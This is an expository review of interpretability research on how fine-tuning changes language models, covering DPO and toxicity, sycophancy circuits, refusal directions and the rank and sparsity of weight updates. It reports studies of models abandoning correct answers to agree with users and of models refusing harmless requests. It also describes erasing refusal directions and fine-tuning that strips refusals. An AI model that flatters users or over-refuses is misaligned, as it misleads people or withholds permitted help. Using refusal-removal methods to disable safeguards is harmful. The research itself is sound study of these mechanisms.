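In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested whether DPO makes models less toxic by quieting toxic neurons. In each original model, they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned best with a toxicity probe and set their activations to their post-DPO averages. If quieting these neurons fully explained DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it does under DPO. The change produced only 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

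Most of the reduction came from small shifts in a large number of neurons. Some neurons write in the toxic direction and became less active, while others write in the opposite direction and became more active. Each kind includes neurons with positive and with negative activations, which gives four groups. Between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons shifted in ways that reduced toxicity, and the rest shifted the other way. When Yang and colleagues set all four toxicity-reducing groups to their post-DPO activations, toxicity fell more than it did under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma.

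Copying half of a model's neurons from its less toxic version would almost certainly make it less toxic, so this result is a weak test. Yang and colleagues also ran a stronger test that used no information from the trained model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, raising or lowering each one based only on how its value vector aligned with the probe. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though scores on a test of text quality fell somewhat. The approach still assumes that toxicity lies along one direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

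The later analysis supports the claim that DPO leaves the mechanisms that produce toxic text in place, but not the claim that it works mainly by routing activations around a few neurons. It also shows that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with a newer method that aims to erase toxic representations. Both methods barely changed the key and value vectors, but the newer one shifted the activations much more.

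### Agreeing with a user's wrong answer

Sycophancy is a harder case because many researchers have attributed it to post-training. Human raters may prefer answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their preferences may learn to agree. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, tested whether the mechanism predates post-training.

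The first experiments used chat models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". The control prompts contained no opinion and instead swapped the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. The model's answer changes in both cases, but in the control it changes because the correct letter changed.

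Chen and colleagues then patched the last token's activations from the original prompt into each of the other two prompts, one layer at a time. For the control, this restored the original letter only from layer 17 onwards, so the model retrieves its answer there. For the prompt with an opinion, patching began to restore the letter at around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model has retrieved any answer, and then biases the retrieval.

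Patching individual heads revealed opinion heads in the early and middle layers, which mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, and answer retrieval heads in the later layers, which mattered with or without one. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with their outputs on the opinion-free prompt cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the option itself, much as LLaMA's circuit carries an object's position. When Chen and colleagues moved an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it had about a fifth of the effect that an answer retrieval head had.

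To test whether post-training had created these heads, they repeated the analysis on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. A base model has no chat template and no settled convention that "I" means the user, so they gave it plain text and replaced the opinion with the statement "The answer is (B)." They then reran the chat model with the same wording inside its chat template, so that differences in phrasing could not explain differences between the models.

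| Comparison of base and chat model | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads among the ten strongest in both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat model's effects on base model's | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect in base model, ten strongest heads | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect in chat model, same heads | 0.116 | 0.118 |

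An effect of 1 would mean that patching one head fully restored the original answer. Post-training barely changed answer retrieval but roughly doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads. The doubling may be somewhat exaggerated, because Chen and colleagues picked the ten early heads for their strength in the chat model. However, the slope covers all the early heads and also exceeds 1.

The conditions still differ in two ways. The chat model kept its template, which may account for part of the amplification. And "The answer is (B)." is not clearly anyone's opinion, so the base model's heads may be responding to a claim in the text rather than deferring to a person. Post-training may have taken an existing sensitivity to claims and tied it to the user. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) offers some support for this. It extracts an addressivity feature from the base model, which roughly tracks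 how far a text is directed at someone, and steers both models with it. In two model families, the steering increased sycophancy more in chat models than in base models.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, and the results depended heavily on the prompt format. When they tested both models in each pair in chat format, post-training appeared to increase this tendency in four of six pairs. But four of the six base models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, post-training significantly reduced the tendency in four pairs and increased it in only one.

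This is consistent with Chen and colleagues, because a stronger signal from the user need not change more answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-probability, and how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The answer can flip only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. Post-training makes models firmer in their own answers, so a chat model may flip less often than its base model even if the suggestion shifts the log-probabilities just as much. The mechanism can also survive a large fall in sycophantic behaviour. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the update from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 at 70 billion parameters reduced sycophancy about tenfold, but the heads behind it could still cause it.

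Gupta and colleagues also looked for the source of the amplification. They copied the base model's query and output weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to and what it outputs, into the chat model's cue-following heads. The chat model abandoned correct answers about as often as before, so the amplification does not come from those weights. These heads still receive their input from the chat model's other layers, so those layers are the more likely source.

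An experiment on later training stages supports this. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints had a stronger effect after the final RL stage than after DPO. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the DPO and RL checkpoints. The swap moved each checkpoint's response to a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

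It takes very little training for a model to use its existing circuit in a new format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, the Llama-3.1-8B base model followed hints in chat format as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. This suggests that this kind of sycophancy does not require training on human approval. The evidence that the finding extends beyond multiple choice is mixed. Chen and colleagues found eight of the same ten opinion heads at work on open-ended trivia questions, but Gupta and colleagues found that the circuit they identified contributed only modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers.

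### What a search for a known mechanism can miss

Researchers can trace a circuit only for something the model already does. LLaMA tracked boxes correctly 66% of the time before fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues compared their two models only on questions usable for both. This choice is sensible, but it excludes any ability that appears only after fine-tuning. Such studies will therefore tend to find that the mechanisms existed before fine-tuning.

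Even for a shared ability, finding the same heads in both models does not show that they work together in the same way, because a list of heads leaves out the connections between them. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracks the connections between components during fine-tuning. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while connections appeared and disappeared mainly in the middle layers. The early layers changed little. The method keeps only the top 5% of connections, so one that grows slightly stronger may count as new.

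Sycophancy is the clearest example of a change that a targeted search could miss. When the user only asks "Are you sure?" without naming another answer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relies on largely different heads than when the user states an opinion. These heads seem to suppress its original answer, and only four of the ten strongest early heads are the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues' comparison with the base model did not include this kind of pushback.

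Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Claims in the prompt swayed every base model, and a professor's claims did so more than an unreliable source's. When a user simply objected without giving a reason, however, base models largely kept their answers, and every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. Someone who treated the opinion heads as the mechanism of sycophancy would conclude that it comes from pretraining and miss the form that emerges in post-training.

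That form of sycophancy may also predate post-training. Base models aren't trained to defend an answer in conversation, and Gupta and colleagues' base model seldom followed hints in chat format either until it was trained on a few hundred assistant examples. Tracing the pushback heads in base models before and after equally light training would show whether post-training created the heads or only activated them.

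## Refusal as one direction or several

Refusal seems to have an unusually simple internal control. In many chat models, one direction in activation space can turn it on or off. Later work has confirmed that this control exists, but has found several mechanisms behind it. Some of them predate post-training, which is surprising because replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" are rare in web text.

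### A direction from two averages

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the average activation on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones at the same layer and token position, a calculation called a difference in means.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests produce (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average to (5, 6), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The difference in means is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. The dot products of this scaled direction with the activations are 8.0 and 7.6 for the harmful requests, and 3.0 and 2.6 for the harmless ones. Averaging cancels out the differences within each group but not other differences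 between the groups, so if the harmful requests were also longer, the direction would partly track length.

When Arditi and colleagues erased this direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. They call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal based on these two results, which don't rule out other directions with the same effects.

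It is also unclear what the direction represents. A well-trained chat model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may represent harm.

### Refusal in base models

Arditi and colleagues assumed that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning, although they also found that four base models already expressed the refusal direction. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested whether base models refuse harmful requests. They gave three base models 100 such requests, formatted as dialogues with an assistant, and counted the completions that opened with a common refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both the base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless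 requests, so the base models were responding to something about the harmful ones.

In two of the three models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model's direction also controlled refusal in the base model, where adding it raised refusals and erasing it nearly eliminated them. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models, much as it strengthened the heads that respond to a user's opinion.

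The result was different for LLaMA 1 7B, which refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralising. Steering the base model with its own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, replies that the model does not understand the request or cannot help. Erasing a refusal direction had little effect on the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, erasing a direction computed from its own activations reduced refusals, but erasing one from the base model did not, so fine-tuning had probably added a new representation.

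One explanation is that LLaMA 1's pretraining text predates ChatGPT, while the other two models' pretraining text may include many ChatGPT refusals from the web. The developers of those two models may also have prepared the pretraining data with the aim of building an assistant. The technical report for Qwen2, the next version of Qwen, describes adding instruction data to pretraining, and Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text for unsafe content. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, so its lower ability could explain the difference.

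In a reply to a comment on the post, Kissane added a fourth model, Pythia 12B, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. It refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and the 48% average is not a stable measure of what the models learned in pretraining.

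Developers can also build safety behaviour into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models trained with regular reflections on safety during pretraining. Before any supervised fine-tuning, attacks succeeded against two such models in 2.9% and 1.0% of cases, compared with 9.9% for a base model trained without the reflections. Refusal in a recent base model therefore may not have come from ordinary web text.

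Part of the refusal mechanism also appears to originate in pretraining. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that certain neurons already separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models, and that alignment training changes where in the prompt they fire. This finding concerns how models recognise harmful requests, which is different from refusing them.

### Judging harm and refusing

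In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying requests that chat models handle wrongly. They recorded activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the answer. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model had answered and for harmless ones that it had refused.

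At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by harmfulness, so a harmless request that the model refused was still closer to the other harmless requests. At the last template token, the mistakes grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this appeared only in the later layers. All three models also refused less often when the prompt lacked the closing template tokens, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

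Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1, meaning they were close to perpendicular. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, steering along the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and steering along the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

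To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions did different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer is "No" for a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

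This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because the judgement changed even though the new answer was a word of agreement. It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction. "No" is a natural way to open a refusal, so steering along that direction may have made the word more likely regardless of the question. Steering the opposite way tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless requests, which fits this explanation.

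Even with this separation, models may not recognise every harmful request they answer. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the activations at the end of the request and tested it on harmful requests that each model had accepted. It identified 94% of them as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. They note that their cut-off between harmful and harmless may not be the best one, so these figures could understate what the activations contain. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found a similar gap across languages, where chat models encoded some requests as harmful but did not refuse them.

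### Cones and independent directions

A difference in means is always a single vector, so it cannot show how many directions control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimisation to search for any direction that met two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it had to prevent refusals without changing answers to harmless prompts.

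They found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone is built from several basis directions **b**<sub>1</sub>, …, **b**<sub>*n*</sub> at right angles to one another. It contains every combination λ<sub>1</sub>**b**<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>*n*</sub>**b**<sub>*n*</sub> in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, if one basis direction points right and the other points up, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, and every direction in that quarter controls refusal. A term with a negative λ would point opposite to its basis direction and could partly cancel that direction's effect.

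Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became less effective. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their activations are larger and have more room for separate directions. Each activation in the 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 numbers, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

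Orthogonal refusal directions can still belong to the same mechanism. Erasing a direction **v** from an activation leaves its component along an orthogonal direction **r** unchanged at that point, but later layers may use **v** to compute **r**. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased either of two orthogonal refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if erasing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer examined. The search found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the one before. Erasing several together had a greater effect than erasing one, as expected if they belonged to partly separate mechanisms.

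The optimisation used the same target answers for every direction, so the mechanisms may be less distinct than they appear. A search through thousands of dimensions might also find a direction that the model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that changing the prompt could alter how strongly the activations expressed one of the independent directions. They did not show that the model uses all of the directions on ordinary prompts.

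### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories covered safety, inappropriate content or professional advice. Two covered tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treated it as human, and two covered incomplete or ambiguous requests. The last covered harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused.

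Each category's direction was the difference between mean activations on 32 prompts that called for refusal and on 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety and content directions were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete requests or missing abilities.

A similarity of 0.5 does not by itself show that two kinds of refusal share anything, because Joad and colleagues used the same pool of harmless prompts for almost every category. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two sides that start at the harmless average have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. Interventions provide stronger evidence for a shared mechanism.

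Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful prompts, which it should refuse, and 100 harmless ones. They chose the prompts so that each model refused half of each group without steering. The table shows the refusal rates without steering and for five of the directions, with the rate on harmful prompts first and the rate on harmless prompts second.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
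|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| General safety | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Ambiguous requests | 96% / 93% | 97% / 93% | 97% / 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control. But at these strengths, most of them make the model refuse almost everything, which would hide any differences in which prompts they affect. Near-total refusal does not explain the whole result, because tests at lower strengths showed the same trade-off between correct and unnecessary refusals. The incomplete-request direction is an exception to the claim that all the directions work alike, since it had almost no effect on Qwen.

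The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that the model was not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

Erasing directions revealed clearer differences. With the general safety direction erased, the models rarely refused for safety reasons, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. These refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

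Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. They ranked latents by how much more often each fired on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. A small group of latents ranked highly across the categories, while a larger group appeared in only one or a few. The larger group included latents associated with legal disclaimers or with replies such as "I don't understand".

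Weighted sums of each category's top latents closely matched that category's direction, with average cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97. Different directions can therefore consist largely of the same latents in different proportions, which would explain why steering along them has such similar effects. The core latents are harder to interpret. When Joad and colleagues had a language model label them, several received labels about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another.

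The 11 directions in released chat models may also partly reflect the order and content of their training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that developers use different training stages and different data to teach models to decline unsafe questions and questions they cannot answer. To control for this, the paper trains models on both kinds of refusal with known methods. Even then, teaching safety refusals first reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while teaching knowledge refusals first preserved them.

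### What a single control shows

A direction can control refusal completely even if the mechanism behind it is complicated. For example, a model might have five detectors, each of which responds to a different kind of unacceptable request by adding an amount *d*<sub>*i*</sub> of a direction **r** to the activation. The model refuses when the total, *d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *d*<sub>5</sub>, passes a threshold. Adding enough **r** makes it refuse regardless of the detectors' outputs, and erasing **r** keeps the total at zero, so it never refuses. A model with one detector, or with fifty, would respond to both interventions the same way.

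In the toxicity experiments, Yang and colleagues could measure toxicity along one direction, but DPO changed it through small shifts in more than half of the neurons they studied. Similarly, one can infer little from the refusal direction about the size or rank of the weight update from safety training. An update that changes every weight slightly could still act mainly by strengthening one direction.

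The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that safety training is thin. Some base models already separate harmful from harmless requests and have a working refusal mechanism, so post-training can build on both. Much of the resulting behaviour also depends on a few directions, which makes it easy to disrupt. But the LLaMA 1 comparison suggests that fine-tuning can also add new refusal representations. The models in that study and in Joad and colleagues' study are small by current standards.

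Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that fine-tuning can undo refusal with little change to the model's representations of harmfulness and refusal. They fine-tuned a chat model to accept harmful requests, then tested it on new ones. The model began to answer them, but its activations at the end of each request still represented the request as harmful almost as strongly as before. The refusal representation also changed little, but it no longer reliably led to a refusal, so the training had probably changed how the model used it when writing an answer.

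## The size, rank and sparsity of weight updates

Tracing a circuit or erasing a direction tests one behaviour at a time. The weight update ΔW includes every change that fine-tuning made, and anyone with the weights from before and after can compute it. Researchers have used its size, its rank and the share of weights it leaves unchanged as evidence that fine-tuning changes a model little. All three figures depend heavily on how researchers measure them, and a small update can still change a model's behaviour a lot.

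### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

The low-rank idea grew out of experiments on how few numbers fine-tuning needs to adjust. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2020) wrote the fine-tuned weights as θ<sub>0</sub> + *Pz*, where θ<sub>0</sub> is the pretrained weights, *P* is a fixed random matrix and *z* is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only *z*. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest *z* that gets close to the score of full fine-tuning, for example 90% of it. For pretrained language models, it was tiny compared with the number of weights.

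Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021, restricts each weight matrix's update separately. It freezes an *m* × *n* matrix *W* and trains an update Δ*W* = *BA*, where *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so the rank of the update cannot exceed *r*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, setting *r* = 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

LoRA's success shows that at least one low-rank update works. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning produces a low-rank update, because many other updates may work equally well and the objective in full fine-tuning doesn't reward low rank. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even though the methods are often treated as equivalent. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured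 full updates directly in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. To capture 90% of an update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), they needed a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people typically use for LoRA.

More recent work has narrowed down when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argued that post-training data contains far too little information to need all of a large model's weights. The company's later summary, *lora primer*, reports that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning in RL even at small ranks, as the company had expected on information-theoretic grounds. For example, a reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit per answer, so even a small adapter can store what the model learns from RL. The 2026 survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* describes an earlier experiment on LLaMA-7B in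 which RL from human feedback worked as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, or slightly better.

In supervised training, a LoRA update of very low rank can have too little capacity for a larger dataset. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Most ranks kept up with full fine-tuning at every dataset size, but ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples.

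The learning rate also affects these comparisons. LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and a poorly chosen rate can make LoRA look worse than it is. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a LoRA adapter scored from almost zero to 20.3% on mathematics, depending only on the rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 84.6% to 82.6% at classifying prompts for safety, with each method's rate fixed in advance. But LoRA had scored 3.4 points lower at its fixed rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning had scored only 0.2 points lower, so the choice of rates could explain the whole gap.

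These results show how much capacity a task needs. To find out what an unrestricted update looks like, researchers have to measure its rank.

### Three measures of rank

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, Δ*W* = Σ σ<sub>*i*</sub>**u**<sub>*i*</sub>**v**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>. Each piece has an input direction **v**<sub>*i*</sub>, an output direction **u**<sub>*i*</sub> and a strength σ<sub>*i*</sub>, called a singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Almost no singular value of a full fine-tuning update is exactly zero, so the rank is nearly always the maximum and researchers use approximate measures of rank instead.

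The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. The effective rank is exp(−Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> log *q*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the singular value σ<sub>*i*</sub> divided by the sum of all the singular values. It equals the number of directions when all are equally strong and falls towards 1 as one of them dominates. The stable rank is Σ σ<sub>*i*</sub>² / σ<sub>1</sub>², the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest.

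Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. All of them exceed 1% of the largest (0.1), so the threshold count is 100. The effective rank is about 88, and the stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2. One could therefore describe this matrix as using every available direction or only about two. About half of its energy lies in one direction, and the rest is spread evenly over the other ninety-nine.

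A random matrix gives a baseline for interpreting these values. If the entries of an *m* × *n* matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the total energy is about *mn* and the largest singular value is about √*m* + √*n*. The stable rank is therefore about *mn*/(√*m* + √*n*)². For a square matrix, this means that even pure noise has a stable rank of only about a quarter of the maximum.

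### Fine-tuning updates compared with noise

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) applied this comparison to each measure. Altaf, an independent researcher, fully fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on a single 6-gigabyte graphics card. Each run used about the same number of tokens, drawn from instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, or Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. For Qwen, Altaf also ran DPO on the instruction-tuned model, once with real preferences and once with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs.

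The table gives the results for Qwen as a share of the maximum rank, averaged over the attention and MLP matrices.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions (SFT) | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.097 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.093 |
| Update from code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.094 |
| Update from shuffled words | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.042 |
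| Update from DPO | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.053 |
| Update from DPO with half the pairs swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.055 |
| Random noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.436 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.178 |

Measured by threshold count, the rank of the instruction update is only about 2% below that of noise. Its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and also lower than that of the pretrained weights. The two measures differ because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise, but most of the energy is in the tail.

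The concentration does not come from learning to be an assistant. In Qwen, training on Wikipedia or code produced updates with nearly the same stable rank as training on instructions. The training data made more difference in SmolLM2, but the instruction update (0.025) still fell between Wikipedia (0.020) and code (0.034). The DPO comparison is stricter because the two runs used the same prompts and answers and differed only in whether the labels contained a preference to learn. The model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, compared with 51% for the control, which is about chance, but their updates had almost the same rank. Altaf has no explanation for why shuffled text, which teaches a model little beyond word frequencies, gave the most concentrated update.

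The training data had more influence on which directions an update used. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of Qwen updates, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space and random directions score about 0.04. Two instruction runs with different random seeds and data samples scored 0.32, while an instruction run and a code run scored 0.20. But the real DPO run overlapped with the swapped control (0.27) almost as much as with a second real run (0.28). So even the strongest directions seem to depend largely on the text and the training procedure, and only slightly on the preferences. The DPO runs used one small model and taught the preferences only weakly, so the preferences might affect the directions more in a stronger run.

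The same pattern appeared in 13 pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold counts were 91% to 99% of the maximum, and the stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. It is hard to tell from these numbers where an update came from, as a mismatch in one of the releases shows. The released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B was not trained from the main published base version, and the two models' weights had a cosine similarity of zero. The difference between these unrelated models still had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the true SFT update.

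### A stable effective rank in a broken model

In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of the full weight matrix *W* before and after post-training, rather than the rank of the update, in released Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It was about 85% of the maximum and barely changed. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial.

Altaf reproduced the measurement for two of their pairs. Post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. Altaf then added random noise to each attention and MLP matrix of the Qwen3-0.6B base model, scaled to the size of that matrix's real post-training update. The effective rank changed by 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. Random updates with exactly the same singular values as the real one reduced accuracy to 5.8%. The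 real update produced the released chat model, which scored 64.5% in its own format.

The effective rank of *W* therefore hardly changes, whether an update ruins a model or turns it into an assistant. This is because adding Δ*W* cannot move any singular value of *W* by more than the largest singular value of Δ*W*, so a modest update leaves the large singular values nearly where they were. The experiment shows that Wu and colleagues' measurement does not support their conclusion, but it does not show that post-training changes a model deeply. It covers only one model and one task. Many of the damaged model's answers hit a length limit, but even among those that finished, only 7% to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the undamaged base model.

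Wu and colleagues also proposed editing a chat model by weakening the tail of its update. Their edit uses the effective rank to set how many of the strongest directions to keep, and scales the others down, typically to a fifth of their strength. In Qwen3-0.6B, these weaker directions contain 1.1% of the update's energy, and Altaf found that the edit had no measurable effect on GSM8K. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter, without selecting directions, raised accuracy by 3.4 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a similar shrinking lowered average accuracy by about 3 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 7.1 points to a gain of 0.9, so the drop could be chance. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of about 5 points on that test from their edit. Altaf's results, from slightly different test settings, rule out a gain that large but not one of 1 to 3 points.

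### Does reinforcement learning leave most weights alone?

An update can also be small because it leaves most weights exactly as they were. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, reported that RL changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, while SFT changes 85% to 94%. They compared released models, mostly with 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after RL, and counted DPO and similar methods as RL.

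The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers, and the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. An update can therefore leave most weights unchanged and still span almost every direction. In two experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well on average as the originals, and over 90% of their weights matched.

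These counts depend on the number format of the checkpoints. Most developers use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, so rounding usually erases a change to a weight *w* that is smaller than about |*w*|/256. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, the Adam optimiser moves a weight by roughly 0.000003 in one step, about 1/26 of the threshold.

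Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, so the small changes still accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes updates that are nearly dense in 32 bits and about 99% sparse in bf16.

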